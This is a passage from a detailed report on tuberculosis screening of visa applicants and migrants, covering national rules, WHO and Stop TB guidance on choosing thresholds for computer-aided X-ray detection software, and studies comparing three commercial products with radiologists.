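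Public Health England made applicants pay for the examination, the X-ray and the laboratory tests, and allowed clinics to charge extra for sputum samples, up to any limit the UK set. Patients also paid for their own treatment. Prices vary by clinic. One approved clinic in Berkshire charges £195 for applicants aged 11 and over, according to *Tuberculosis testing in the UK*. A wrong flag therefore costs the authority almost nothing, and a clinic that charges for sputum tests may even gain from one. As some protection against abuse, the UK and its partner countries audit X-ray examinations at random and can disbar a radiologist.

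At the clinic described in *Tuberculosis testing in Namibia*, an applicant with no sign of TB receives a certificate on the day of the examination, while one with an abnormal X-ray may wait up to eight weeks for the final results. The wait uses up time that the applicant needs later.

| | Clear X-ray | Suspicious X-ray, no TB found | TB found |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Clearance valid for 6 months | Wait of at least 8 weeks, then clearance valid for 3 months | Supervised treatment before travel |
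| United Kingdom (2019 rules) | Certificate valid for 6 months from the X-ray | Wait of up to about 11 weeks, out of the same 6 months | No certificate; new screening at least 6 months after the first |

In the slowest British case, a wrongly flagged applicant received a certificate with about 15 weeks left on it. A student with a fixed start date could lose their place without being ill. An applicant who did not return for sputum collection within seven days of the X-ray could no longer get a certificate.

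British clinics had no duty to treat people they diagnosed with TB. The physician gave the patient a referral letter and clear advice to seek treatment at once. After completing treatment, the patient could apply for screening again and pay the standard fee a second time. Relatives travelling with the patient received certificates that lasted three months instead of six.

### When a positive result ends the job

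Malaysia requires foreign workers to take a TB test in their home country and screens them again after they arrive. The screening programme certifies a worker who tests positive as unsuitable for employment in Malaysia and notifies the nearest district health office, according to a letter that Azizan Abdul Aziz, president of the Malaysian Medical Association, wrote to the health news site CodeBlue in early 2024. The same rule applies to every other condition on the list, which had just grown to include filariasis, hepatitis C and methamphetamine use. The programme counted 6,413 cases of TB among foreign workers in 2023, nearly twice as many as hepatitis B, the next most common condition.

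Azizan supports the screening and reads the cases found after arrival as a sign that sending countries do not follow the requirements. That may explain some cases, but a worker can also fall ill after a clear first X-ray, and two clinics with different thresholds can reach different conclusions about the same healthy lungs. The letter does not specify whether the 6,413 cases rest on X-rays alone or on laboratory results, which would help to separate these explanations.

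Exclusion also changes which threshold an applicant with TB would prefer. In the illustrative costs, an applicant with TB gains $17,000 from detection, which allows for a delay to their plans but not for having to abandon them. A worker who would lose more than $17,000 in wages by being sent home would be worse off if detected and, like a healthy applicant, would prefer that the software flagged no one. Such a worker also has a reason to hide a cough, so exclusion can make people with TB harder to find outside the screening programme, including those the X-ray missed.

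The American rule gives a patient much better reasons to cooperate, because treatment is the route to the visa. The British rule fell in between, since a diagnosis delayed the move but did not prevent it, provided that the patient could find and afford treatment at home.

### Second readings and appeal

Wrongly flagged people have few ways to contest the reading. CDC provides no procedure for an applicant to appeal a radiologist's interpretation or request another. It offers an expert consultation service for difficult cases during treatment, but only to panel physicians and their staff. The waiver is for patients already in treatment, so it does not help someone who disputes the diagnosis.

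The British procedures for X-rays, sputum tests and certificates in 2019 also included no appeal, and applicants signed a form acknowledging that "the physician has the final decision". They received a copy of an abnormal X-ray and the radiologist's report, which they could show to another doctor, but the clinic did not have to accept that doctor's opinion. Applicants could not substitute a different test for active TB for the X-ray, even at their own expense. Negative sputum tests did not guarantee a certificate, since the physician could still classify the applicant as a TB case on clinical grounds. Under the Immigration Rules, an official can waive the certificate if the applicant is unable to obtain one and a waiver is reasonable. This could conceivably help someone in an unusual position, but the waiver is discretionary and does not lead to a review of the medical decision.

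At most of the sites that supplied images to Lee and colleagues, two or three radiologists read every X-ray as quality control. Whether a second reading helps a healthy applicant depends on how the clinic combines the two. Suppose each reader wrongly flags 5% of healthy people, and their errors are independent. A clinic that requires sputum after one suspicious reading would flag 9.75% of healthy applicants, while one that requires both readers to agree would flag 0.25%. In practice readers tend to hesitate over the same scars, so the difference would be smaller. Requiring both readers to agree also misses more cases of tuberculosis.

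The same arithmetic applies when software is one of the readers. A clinic will send more healthy people for sputum tests than before if it uses CAD to catch what its radiologist missed, and fewer if it uses CAD to double-check the radiologist's suspicions. An applicant who is told only that a computer and a doctor examined the X-ray can't tell which way the clinic uses the software.

### What the rules leave to the clinic

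Neither CDC's instructions nor the 2019 British rules on reading X-rays mention AI or a score threshold. Both require a radiologist to interpret the image, so a clinic that let software clear applicants on its own would break them. Neither forbids running software alongside the radiologist. CDC has built an image model, mainly to check the quality of readings afterwards, and visa screening centres in Abu Dhabi already use software to read X-rays. Malaysia's health ministry has published an assessment of the technology by Md Fuzi, Abdul Rani and colleagues, *Computer-Aided Detection or Artificial Intelligence for Chest X-Ray*.

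A clinic that added software would have to choose the threshold itself or accept the manufacturer's default, because the authority has set none. The choice would be harder than in an ordinary health programme, because the American rule applies to people from countries with very different rates of TB. If 1 applicant in 5,000 has the disease, threshold A from the decision-theory example wrongly flags 4,999 more people than threshold B for each extra case it finds. If 3 in 1,000 have it, the figure is 332. Using a single threshold at all panel sites would therefore imply that a missed case matters about fifteen times as much in the country with less TB, although applicants from both countries are travelling to the same place.

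Fewer people may soon make that choice in the British system. In August 2026 the Home Office's *Global Tuberculosis Screening Service* (2026) invited suppliers to discuss a worldwide contract that could cover everything from booking and payment to clinical testing and quality assurance. The department is considering several models, including regional contracts and outsourced management. The notice lists complaints handling among the services but does not mention AI or the reading of X-rays. If one supplier ran most of the clinics, it could adopt one product and one threshold for applicants on several continents. That threshold would be easier to audit, but a badly chosen one would harm more applicants.

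The rules on consent would also need interpretation. British clinics had to explain the entire screening process, its risks and any alternatives in a language that the applicant understood, and applicants could withdraw until the screening was complete. On a natural reading, the duty to explain would cover software that helps to decide who gives sputum. Clinics would then need to tell applicants that the image gets a score, what happens if the score is above the threshold, and who chose the threshold.

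### Whom the screening serves

Governments have good reasons to screen people for TB before they move. Lee and colleagues report that in 2021 the United States recorded 12.5 cases per 100,000 people born abroad, compared with 0.8 per 100,000 people born in the country, and that people born abroad accounted for 71.4% of all reported cases. Migrant screening has been linked to earlier detection and fewer hospital stays, which benefit the patient as well as the destination country.

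The same American figures also point to a limit of X-ray screening, because some people who carry the bacterium fall ill only years after they arrive, when a clear X-ray from the visa examination is no longer relevant. The 2019 British programme did not look for this latent infection before entry. The American blood test does, but an applicant with latent infection may travel without treatment, because the infection cannot spread at that stage. Lowering the threshold would not find these people, since their lungs look normal. Many routes into the United Kingdom also have no screening before entry, according to the government's migrant health guide *Tuberculosis (TB)*, so a visa applicant may wait ten weeks over an old scar while someone arriving by another route has no X-ray.

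The main ethical objection concerns compulsion. Applicants for British visas could formally refuse the tests, but had to accept that refusing might harm their application. A person who wants to join a spouse or take up a job can hardly treat that as a free choice. They must also agree to share their results and X-rays with the immigration authorities, so the doctor who examines them is working partly for the body that will decide their case. In ordinary medicine a patient can weigh a test's benefits against its burdens and decline, but here the state has weighed them with its own costs in mind.

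Defenders of screening can reply that people in the destination country have not consented to the risk of infection either. This is a strong argument, but it does not justify every consequence of a positive result. Treatment before travel serves both of WHO's purposes by giving the patient early care and reducing transmission in both countries. Dismissing a worker protects Malaysian workplaces from that person, but unless someone also treats them, it moves the patient and the risk of transmission elsewhere.

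If screening is meant to protect people in the destination country, there is also a case for that country paying more of the cost. Its government could pay for the sputum tests, or hold a university place or job offer open while the cultures grow. This would be fairer to healthy applicants and would give the authority a reason to care about false positives.

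## How thresholds are meant to be set and how staff say they are set

The American and British rules for visa screening set no threshold for CAD, so a clinic that added it would have to look elsewhere for advice. The main sources are WHO and the Stop TB Partnership, a UN-hosted organisation that also offers CAD software through its procurement service. Both wrote their advice for health programmes that look for TB among the people they serve.

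### WHO's calibration study

WHO's April 2021 toolkit, *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters*, gives the fullest instructions. It is for programmes that have already decided to use CAD. A programme sets its threshold with a calibration study, which compares CAD scores with laboratory results in the kind of people it intends to screen.

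It first has to define those people and the setting. Several clinics can share one study if they screen similar people under similar conditions. Otherwise WHO expects separate studies, such as one for patients in a city hospital and another for miners at a health centre. Panel clinics in countries with very different rates of TB would presumably need separate studies too.

In the main version of the study, the programme invites everyone aged 15 or over eligible for screening, one after another. Each person who agrees has an X-ray, receives a CAD score and gives one or two sputum samples, whatever the score. Testing people with low scores is expensive, but without it the programme could not count the cases the software misses.

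The size of the study depends on how precisely the programme wants to know the sensitivity. To estimate a sensitivity *Se* to within 5 percentage points, it needs about

1.96² × *Se* × (1 − *Se*) / 0.05²

people with confirmed TB. That comes to 138 people if the sensitivity is 90% and 384 if it is 50%. In a group with a prevalence of 0.3%, finding 138 cases means testing about 46,000 people. At WHO's assumed price of $13 a test, the tests would cost about $600,000. Ten clinics that each processed ten tests a day, twenty days a month, would need 23 months. Even then, a measured sensitivity of 90% would be compatible with anything from 15 to 45 missed cases among the 300 in the earlier example.

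WHO warns that this design may not suit groups with a prevalence below 1%. It offers a cheaper alternative, a case-control study, in which the programme selects people with confirmed TB and people without it from existing records. For a sensitivity of 90%, 138 of each are enough, but WHO cautions that the people selected may not represent those the software will later screen.

Visa clinics have many records, but these are unsuitable for setting a threshold because the clinics take sputum mainly from applicants whose X-rays a radiologist found suspicious. Most of the TB cases in their files are therefore cases a radiologist could see, and most of the people with negative sputum tests have abnormal lungs. A study using these files would probably overstate the software's sensitivity and understate its specificity. A programme aiming for 90% sensitivity would then set the threshold too high and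 miss more cases than it expected.

WHO recommends a rapid molecular test such as Xpert for calibration, with culture as a fallback, whereas CDC relies on culture before it lets an adult travel. An applicant who recently finished treatment and still carries traces of dead bacteria could therefore count as a case in the calibration study but as free of active disease under CDC's rules.

When the data are complete, the programme uploads them to an online tool and enters the size of the population, the prevalence and the price of follow-up testing. For every possible threshold, the tool estimates the number of cases found and missed, the number of people wrongly flagged, and the cost of follow-up tests in total and per case found. In the example of 100,000 applicants, with tests at $13 each, moving from threshold B to threshold A would add $143,000, or about $4,300 for each of the 33 extra cases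 found. These estimates leave out the applicants' own losses. Adding the illustrative $500 for each wrongly flagged applicant raises the cost to about $170,000 per extra case. If applicants also pay for the tests, an authority could enter a price of zero, and the tool's cost estimates would then give it no reason to avoid even the lowest threshold.

WHO leaves the final choice to the programme, which has to decide what it wants from screening and what costs it will accept. The tool displays Youden's index, which WHO advises users to consider alongside their own priorities. The tool also allows separate thresholds by age, HIV status or history of TB, which might help the man with the scar. These are optional, and a programme that expects a sensitivity of 70% needs to sample 323 people with TB and 323 without in each group. A visa clinic would struggle to find 323 applicants who had recovered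 from TB and then fallen ill with it again.

### Four ways to choose a threshold

The Stop TB Partnership's *Introduction to Threshold Selection* presents the full study as one of four options. It is a module of a training course that the organisation developed with the American aid agency USAID. The course opens with the USAID IDDS Project's *WHO Policy Update on TB Screening for Early Case Finding* (2022) and refers users to WHO's toolkit for the full study.

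| Strategy | What happens to the threshold | Sputum results |
|---|---|---|
| Set and forget | It stays the same throughout | None |
| Reactive adjustment | Staff move it in small steps after an unwanted outcome | Results from the programme's own testing |
| Iterative calibration | Staff analyse data in rounds until they reach a target | From everyone, or only from people above the threshold |
| Full calibration study | Staff choose it from the study's results | From everyone |

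With "set and forget", a programme takes its threshold from earlier experience, published research or the manufacturer. The course warns that this assumes the software will perform the same in a new population, which is unlikely, but accepts it as a compromise where resources are short. *The rise of artificial intelligence reading of chest X-rays* says that users need to select their own thresholds, but that some sites may lack the data and resources to do so.

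The Stop TB Partnership and Google proposed iterative calibration, in which a programme sets a target, such as the share of Xpert tests that should be positive, and adjusts the threshold until it meets that target. Using sputum results only from people above the threshold makes this much cheaper, but those results mainly help to justify raising the threshold. If the threshold is 50 and people with scores between 50 and 55 almost never have TB, the programme can reasonably raise it to 55. But it has no results for people with scores between 45 and 50, so it can find out what a lower threshold would gain only by trying one.

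Adjusting the threshold in response to problems can be skewed in a similar way. The course gives two examples of results that might prompt a change, which are that the software misses many people with TB or that few follow-up tests are positive. A community programme sees the second in its laboratory reports but may never see the first. Entry screening could well have the opposite imbalance. An authority may learn of a missed case when a traveller falls ill after arrival, but may hear little about wrongly flagged applicants, most of whom pay for their tests, wait and eventually travel. If the authority reacts only to what it notices, it will tend to lower the threshold.

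The course illustrates the trade-off with 15 people, three of whom have TB. A threshold of 75 leads to one test and finds one case, 50 leads to three tests and finds two cases, and 35 leads to seven tests and finds all three. The course recommends 75 to save on tests, 50 when resources are limited and 35 when there is no limit on testing. In this scheme, the only reason to set a higher threshold is to use fewer tests, and the choice doesn't require considering how being wrongly flagged affects an applicant.

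In one exercise in the course, trainees use graphs from TB screening centres in Bangladesh to choose thresholds for different programmes, including one for immigration. A community project with a small budget wants to cut Xpert tests by 60%, while the immigration programme "needs to achieve at least 95 percent sensitivity". The course does not explain why immigration needs a higher figure than the 90% it gives as WHO's target for triage. Its figures for an older version of CAD4TB show how higher sensitivity can require many more Xpert tests. At a threshold of 70, the software caught 80% of cases and avoided 55% of Xpert tests. At 50, it caught 97% but avoided only 30%. The software would flag a much smaller share of visa applicants, who are mostly healthy, but the pattern would be similar. It is plausible that a destination country would want very high sensitivity, and this is easy to assume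 when the exercise counts tests but leaves out waiting times.

### Manufacturers' defaults and official approval

Lunit and Qure.ai publish default thresholds, while Delft Imaging, the Dutch company behind CAD4TB, expects users to determine their own. The difference is smaller in practice, since the Ghanaian cost study used a manufacturer's default of 51 for CAD4TB. WHO notes that the accuracy of the same product at the same threshold varied substantially between settings. A clinic that keeps a default therefore lets a company choose the balance between missed cases and false positives for a population the company may never have studied.

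A programme that buys CAD4TB through the Stop TB Partnership's procurement service also gets a small calibration study. Delft analyses up to 200 local X-rays, 100 showing TB and 100 "normal", and advises on a threshold. This is much better than nothing for a new user, but with 100 TB cases, an estimated sensitivity of 90% has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. The "normal" images could be a bigger problem. If they show only clear lungs, the sample leaves out healthy people with lung scars, who will also be screened, and the threshold will look more specific than it will be in use.

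The course also says that only the manufacturer can change the threshold, in a part of the software that users cannot reach, and advises programmes to contact the company. So the programme decides on the threshold, but the manufacturer has to make the change. This makes it harder for an applicant to find out who set the threshold, because the clinic can refer to the manufacturer's settings and the manufacturer can reply that it followed the client's instructions.

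Chen and colleagues point out that neither WHO's recommendation on CAD nor its 2025 statement on six approved products sets a universal threshold. An operator could still run an approved product at a threshold that missed half the cases, and no one could tell from the approval.

WHO has good reason not to set a single threshold, because it would suit some populations badly. But WHO's position assumes that a national TB programme or similar body is willing to calibrate the threshold and has an interest in avoiding both missed cases and false positives. In entry screening, the health ministry of the country where the clinic is located may have no role in choosing the threshold.

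### Whom the guidance addresses

WHO wrote its toolkit for national TB programmes and other implementers. The course draws on a longer handbook, the Stop TB Partnership's *Screening and Triage for TB using Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) Technology*, which lists its intended readers as health officials, managers, IT professionals, radiologists, radiographers, clinicians, technical partners and donors. The list does not include immigration authorities or the people being X-rayed.

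Those people do have a part in WHO's procedure, as participants in the calibration study. They can refuse to join, and an ethics committee reviews the protocol. But once they have given sputum, they have no say in which threshold the programme chooses from the results.

Even this limited role would be awkward at a visa clinic. Staff running the study would ask healthy-looking applicants for sputum that the entry rules do not require, and applicants who tested positive could lose their visa, at least for a time. Those with a cough would have a reason to decline, which would distort the results. In its course, the Stop TB Partnership advises against using a calibration study to make clinical decisions, but a panel physician who learned that an applicant had infectious TB could hardly follow that advice and issue a clearance.

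Patient organisations have started to ask for more influence over AI in TB care. Citro, Zaidi and colleagues (2025) wrote the letter *Strengthening the TB response with artificial intelligence and the right to health* with members of patient groups in Ukraine and Indonesia. They warn of risks to privacy, safety and fairness, and discuss community-led monitoring, in which people who use a service help check on it. This could help people with TB, but it may do less for healthy applicants who are wrongly flagged, since they have no disease in common and few would join a patient group.

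### What implementers say

Accounts from people who use CAD show that working programmes rarely follow the recommended procedure. *Early user perspectives on using computer-aided detection software* (Creswell, Vo and colleagues, 2023) brings together experience from nine countries with high rates of TB. It is a perspective article by 14 authors, several of whom had run such programmes, and not an interview study with a defined sample. Some of them work for the Stop TB Partnership, which promotes and supplies the software. That makes their general enthusiasm for CAD unsurprising and gives their criticism of WHO's procedure more weight.

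They say calibration studies of the kind WHO recommends tend to be impractical because of the time and money involved. A study delays the start of screening, and a programme has to repeat it when the software or the screened population changes. Early users followed no common method. Some adopted threshold scores in advance, and experienced users analysed their own data as they went along, often working closely with the software developers.

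The article reports that implementers most valued being able to raise the threshold when laboratories or staff were overstretched and lower it elsewhere in the same campaign to find more cases. It adds that some human readers, by contrast, found it hard to change their professional habits.

This flexibility is an advantage for a community programme. In visa screening, it would mean that two applicants with identical X-rays could have different outcomes because one came when the laboratory was busy. A changing threshold might still be defensible, for instance if a backlog of cultures was keeping healthy people waiting for months. But an authority that wanted to treat applicants alike would need to record each change and the reason for it.

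The article also describes a cheaper check that could suit visa clinics. For a short time, the software and a radiologist read the same images, and staff collect sputum from everyone whose image either one finds abnormal. If nobody flagged only by the radiologist turns out to have TB, the article concludes that the software at that threshold is as sensitive as the radiologist. Most community programmes have too few radiologists for this, but American and British rules already require one to read every image. A clinic could run the software without acting on its results and later look up the scores of applicants whose cultures were positive. In the example of 100,000 applicants, a radiologist who caught 90% of cases would supply 270 cases with no extra sputum tests. The method misses cases that neither the radiologist nor the software detects, so it measures the software's sensitivity only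 relative to the radiologist's.

Trust in the scores varies. Some general practitioners liked the heat maps, coloured overlays that mark suspicious areas on the X-ray, but others found high scores hard to interpret when the patient had a condition other than TB. Creswell and colleagues warn that relying too much on high scores can lead doctors to diagnose TB without laboratory confirmation. This is a particular concern where a physician can refuse a certificate on clinical grounds despite negative sputum tests, as the 2019 British instructions allowed. A high score, such as 85, may then count against an applicant again even after the sputum tests come back negative.

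### Staff and participants in Manila

*Implementing computer‑aided detection for TB active case finding* (Phillips, Galvan and colleagues, 2026) gives a more systematic account from the Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) project in Manila's Tondo district. Carnimeo and colleagues first matched this project's threshold to the radiologists' referral rate and later raised it. Between January and April 2023, a few months after the project introduced CAD4TB, the researchers interviewed 31 people: eight MSF managers and staff, four physicians in charge of health centres, three members of the city's TB programme and 16 people who had just been screened. They also held three group discussions with 19 community leaders and observed the site for four hours. MSF ran the project and employed some of the researchers, which may have made staff more open about technical problems and made the people who had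 been screened more polite.

Staff said setting a threshold was difficult from the beginning and took a lot of technical help. They wanted to catch every case, but the laboratory could process only a limited number of samples, and slow results would have delayed treatment for people who often moved. Several described the right threshold as a "sweet spot" that shifted with the number of working test machines and the number of people who came. One wondered whether the existing threshold still worked now that more than a hundred people were arriving.

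These accounts fit the Stop TB Partnership's reactive adjustment much better than WHO's calibration study. They also show how a shortage of tests can accidentally protect healthy people. With unlimited laboratory capacity, the same staff would probably have wanted a lower threshold.

Before the software was introduced, radiologists decided who gave sputum. Afterwards the decision depended on the software's score, and radiologists read only the X-rays that scored above the threshold. Some staff still felt responsible for the outcome and wanted to be able to override the software, both to test people it had cleared and to spare healthy people the test. One staff member wanted to test people with low scores but reconsidered because of the resources the tests would use.

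Radiologists also had to write reports on flagged images that looked normal to them. One admitted to ticking the kind of lesion that the software suggested "even though I don't agree". The remark concerns the early weeks of one project, and the practice may be uncommon, but it matters for any system in which a radiologist reads after the software. Such a report would appear to show that a doctor had independently confirmed the software's result, so an applicant who took it to another doctor would be arguing against two readings when there had really been one. A clinic could avoid this by having the radiologist record an opinion before seeing the score, or at least by adding a "normal" box to the form.

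Staff confidence fell when the software and the radiologists disagreed, but improved as the team reviewed how many people had TB at different scores and adjusted the threshold to match. Staff said they had also learned that older people with past lung disease often scored in the 40s and 50s without having TB, and that a threshold chosen with one X-ray machine might not work with another. Visa clinic staff would find it harder to build this trust. They may wait two months for culture results, and they could not change the threshold if a contractor set a single one for clinics on several continents.

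Phillips and colleagues also worried that storing large amounts of screening data can leave national programmes politically dependent on technologies and the donors behind them, a point they attribute to *Tweaking algorithms* (2024), by David, Onno and colleagues.

### What the screened say, and who has not been asked

Half of the 16 screened people interviewed in Tondo had scores above the threshold. Most knew little about the software, but liked getting quick results without a queue or a return visit. One man said that a computer "doesn't make mistakes". Others trusted doctors more, and some wrongly believed that the software could detect every disease. One woman was confused because her X-ray was negative but her sputum was positive. Phillips and colleagues report no opinions from this group on where the threshold should be, which is understandable because hardly anyone had told them that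 there was a threshold to choose.

A few participants had come because they needed a TB report to start a job, and it was unclear whether employers would accept the one they received. They are the closest this study comes to visa applicants, because they mainly wanted a document clearing them, and a flag would have threatened that even if they were healthy. But the screening was free and voluntary, and no visa depended on it. The researchers also spoke to participants at the site right after screening, so most of those above the threshold could not yet know how much trouble a wrong flag would cause.

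Other research on users' views concerns similar programmes. Barrett, Creswell and colleagues (2022) wrote in *User perspectives on the use of X-rays and computer-aided detection for TB* that user experiences were not well documented. Useni, Eneogu and colleagues (2025) included clients as well as health workers in *Operational feasibility of the ultra-portable digital X-rays with Computer-Aided Detection (CAD)*, but they studied community screening in Nigeria. None of these studies asked visa applicants about CAD.

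The most important number in the decision-theory example therefore has no evidence behind it. The illustrative $500 loss from a wrong flag might be far too low for a student who misses the start of a course, or too high for someone who planned to travel in a year anyway. It is also unknown whether applicants would accept more wrong flags if the tests were free, or whether they realise that software may be reading their X-rays. A useful study would copy the Tondo design by recruiting people on both sides of the threshold, but would interview them again after the cultures came back, when those with negative results could say what they had lost by waiting. The interviewers would have to be independent of the clinic, because applicants are unlikely to criticise people about to decide on their certificates.

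## Accuracy studies on stored X-rays of migrants

Clinics keep each visa applicant's X-ray with the radiologist's reading and any sputum results, so researchers can run CAD software on old images and compare its scores with what the clinic found. Two studies have done this with X-rays of people bound for the United States. One compared three commercial products, and the other used a model that CDC built to check its clinics' work.

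### Three products on one archive

The International Organization for Migration (IOM), a United Nations agency, examines many refugees and immigrants before they travel. *Diagnostic accuracy of three computer-aided detection systems for detecting pulmonary tuberculosis* (Gelaw, Kik and colleagues, 2023) used X-rays taken at 31 IOM centres in 18 countries between October 2014 and December 2017. The researchers included staff of IOM, FIND and CDC. They worked independently of the systems' manufacturers, who had never seen the images.

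The team took records from the busiest centres first and drew two samples. The first had 589 people whose sputum grew TB bacteria and 865 whose sputum did not. The second had 590 people whose X-ray suggested TB and 866 whose X-ray did not. After removing duplicates and 20 images that the study's radiologists rejected, the team could compare the software with radiologists on 2,812 people. Of these, 1,769 also had a sputum result from within 14 days of the X-ray.

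Of those 1,769 people, 533, or 30%, had TB. TB is far rarer among ordinary applicants. The Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Tuberculosis identified through offshore pre-migration health screening 2023* reports 632 active cases in 977,198 visa examinations, or 65 per 100,000. Gelaw and colleagues needed hundreds of cases to measure sensitivity precisely, so they collected many more than an ordinary intake would contain.

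Most of the 533 people with TB would have been hard to find without an X-ray. Only 19 reported a symptom such as a cough or fever, though applicants have a reason not to mention one. The laboratory saw no bacteria under the microscope in samples from 371 of the 533.

The researchers installed CAD4TB version 6, Lunit INSIGHT version 4.9.0 and qXR version 2 on an IOM server and compared each product's results with two reference standards. Under the culture standard, a person counted as having TB if at least one of three sputum cultures, or an Xpert test, was positive. Under the radiological standard, two IOM radiologists with ten years' experience of TB screening each re-read half of the images without seeing the scores or the original readings. An image counted as positive if it was highly suggestive of active TB, or if it might show old, healed TB and the radiologist could not rule out active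 disease.

### What the default thresholds missed

Lunit supplied three default thresholds for its product, Qure.ai supplied two for qXR, and CAD4TB came with none. The table shows how the defaults performed under the culture standard and which thresholds would have matched the radiologists' sensitivity.

| Product | Threshold | Origin of the threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
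| qXR | 0.75 | Default for "high-risk" TB | 26.8% | 93.0% |
| qXR | 0.55 | Default for routine screening | 56.7% | 78.8% |
| Lunit | 0.45 | Default favouring specificity | 72.6% | 82.6% |
| Lunit | 0.30 | Middle default | 78.0% | 76.3% |
| Lunit | 0.15 | Default favouring sensitivity | 84.2% | 65.5% |
| qXR | 0.19 | Matched to radiologists | 98.1% | 12.0% |
| Lunit | 0.013 | Matched to radiologists | 98.3% | 15.8% |
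| CAD4TB | 26 | Matched to radiologists | 98.2% | 6.5% |
| Radiologists | none | | 98.3% | 13.7% |

qXR missed 231 of the 533 people with TB at its routine default threshold and 390 at its "high-risk" default, while the radiologists missed 9. Lunit missed 84 at its most cautious default, and its threshold had to be lowered to 0.013, less than a tenth of that default, to match the radiologists.

Small changes in the middle of the scale also mattered. Raising qXR's threshold from 0.49 to 0.55 missed 60 more people with TB and flagged 100 fewer people without it. A clinic that rounded its threshold to the nearest tenth could accidentally make a change of about that size.

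Qure.ai's website summarises the study under the heading *AI chest X-ray screening shows radiologist-comparable accuracy in migrant TB checks*. The heading fairly describes qXR at a threshold of 0.19, where it detected 98.1% of cases and was nearly as specific as the radiologists, but not at the thresholds Qure.ai supplied. A clinic that bought qXR because of the heading and kept the default threshold would have had a much less sensitive test than its radiologists, although it would also have sent far fewer healthy people for sputum tests.

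The comparison with radiologists is also an easy test, because they flagged 86.3% of the people without TB. A clinic that picked 86.3% of people at random would catch about the same share of the cases. When Gelaw and colleagues set each product's threshold to match the radiologists' specificity, all three caught between 95.9% and 99.1% of cases. The products differed much more at stricter thresholds. At about 90% sensitivity, specificity was 54.5% for Lunit, 32.4% for qXR and 23.0% for CAD4TB. None reached WHO's 2014 minimum of 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity.

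### Why the radiologists look so bad

The radiologists' specificity of 13.7% means they wrongly suspected 86% of the healthy applicants in the comparison. A clinic could hardly function at that rate, but the figure results from CDC's rule on who gives sputum. Healthy people with clear lungs are usually exempt, so they seldom have the culture result they need to be included in a comparison based on cultures.

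The study's radiologists found the X-rays of 1,781 of the 2,812 people suspicious, and only 40 of those 1,781 had no sputum result. Of the 1,031 people whose X-rays they did not find suspicious, 826 had no sputum result. The comparison with culture results therefore leaves out most of the healthy people whom a radiologist would have correctly cleared. This verification bias, which arises when mostly people already under suspicion receive the confirming test, makes both radiologists and software look less specific than they are.

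CDC's own records indicate the size of the effect. CDC trained its model on 152,012 X-rays that Lee and colleagues describe as broadly representative of the American screening programme. The clinics' radiologists had marked 7,157 of them (4.7%) as suggestive of TB, and 150 of the full 152,012 came from people with a positive smear or culture at that examination. Even if all 150 had suspicious X-rays, the radiologists wrongly suspected about 7,000 of the nearly 152,000 people without a positive test, a specificity of about 95%. In the other set of records, radiologists working under the same American rules were 14% specific.

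The same correction lowers the estimated share of applicants that software would flag. Measured against radiologists' readings, Lunit at a threshold of 0.15 flagged 53.1% of the suspicious X-rays and 1.6% of the others. If 4.7% of applicants' X-rays were suspicious, it would flag about 4% of all applicants, or about 4,000 in 100,000. The specificity of 65.5% in the table implies more than 34%, or about 34,000. The 4% estimate is rough, because suspicious X-rays in Gelaw's study came from people with active disease much more often than they would among applicants.

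Verification bias makes sensitivity look higher than it is, and the records can't be used to correct for this. Suppose radiologists suspect 4,700 of 100,000 applicants, and cultures find TB in 270 of them. The records will show almost no missed cases, because few of the other 95,300 applicants gave sputum. The radiologists' sensitivity would be 85% if 1 in 2,000 of those people had TB (48 missed cases), but 59% if 1 in 500 had it (191 missed cases). Sung and colleagues also report that CAD's accuracy is hard to estimate, partly because few people with low scores get confirmatory tests.

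### Which findings survive

Gelaw and colleagues acknowledge the bias, and they are partly right to argue that the comparison between the three products and the radiologists still holds because the bias affected them all to a similar extent.

The finding about the default thresholds is the most secure. Nearly all the people with TB in the culture sample had X-rays that a radiologist had found suspicious, so their TB was easier to see. qXR still missed 43% of these cases at its routine threshold, so it is unlikely to do better on the cases radiologists overlook.

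The claim that software and radiologists are equally good is weaker, because radiologists' suspicion largely decided who was in the sample. If the original radiologist missed a case of TB that the software would have caught, that person would normally have gone home without a sputum test. The study therefore had very little chance of showing that software was better than a radiologist at finding TB.

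The ranking of the products by culture is also less certain than it looks. A product that agrees closely with radiologists can add little in a group they have already picked out, but in an ordinary intake it would score better because it would recognise all the clear lungs. CAD4TB came last under the culture standard but agreed with the radiologists as well as any product did, so the culture sample may understate how well it would perform at a visa clinic.

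The culture sample does show how well each product separates active TB from everything else that looks like it. Lunit was clearly the best at this, which matters to applicants with old scars that could be mistaken for active TB.

### When the standard decides who wins

The two standards put the products in a different order.

| Product | AUC, culture standard | AUC, radiological standard | Specificity at about 90% sensitivity, culture | Specificity at about 90% sensitivity, radiological |
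|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunit | 0.85 | 0.87 | 54.5% | 45.5% |
| qXR | 0.75 | 0.81 | 32.4% | 37.5% |
| CAD4TB | 0.71 | 0.87 | 23.0% | 54.6% |

At 90% sensitivity, CAD4TB ranks last against the culture standard but first against the radiological one. Gelaw and colleagues suggest that Lunit may be better at detecting signs of active disease and CAD4TB at detecting old, healed TB, which radiologists can see but laboratories cannot culture. They also suggest that some developers may have trained their products on radiologists' readings and others on laboratory results. An authority that wants software to imitate its radiologists could therefore use the same study to choose a different product from one that wants to find infectious people.

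The disagreement runs through the sample itself. The next table sets the radiologists' readings of the 1,769 X-rays against the sputum results.

| What the radiologists saw | TB | No TB | Share with TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly suggestive of active TB | 495 | 686 | 42% |
| Possibly old, healed TB, but active TB not ruled out | 24 | 359 | 6% |
| Abnormal but not suggestive of TB, follow-up needed | 5 | 24 | 17% |
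| Remotely suggestive of old TB, minimal risk | 3 | 53 | 5% |
| Normal | 6 | 114 | 5% |

Under the radiological standard, the first two rows are positive, a total of 1,564 X-rays. (The article's text gives 178 positive and 1,591 negative for this group, apparently with the labels swapped.) The radiologists' published sensitivity of 98.3% and specificity of 13.7% roughly match these counts only if the third row also counts as a flag. Without it, sensitivity would be 97.4% and specificity 15.5%.

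The two standards classify 1,059 of the 1,769 people (60%) differently. Of these, 1,045 had suspicious X-rays but negative cultures. Software that agreed with every culture result would leave them unflagged, so its sensitivity would be only 33% by the radiological standard. If it instead agreed with every radiologist's reading, it would flag all 1,045, and they would count as false positives by the culture standard. A buyer therefore needs to know which standard a manufacturer used to measure the accuracy it advertises.

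The man who had TB in his twenties probably belongs in the second row. Developers who use radiologists' readings to train a product train it to flag people like him.

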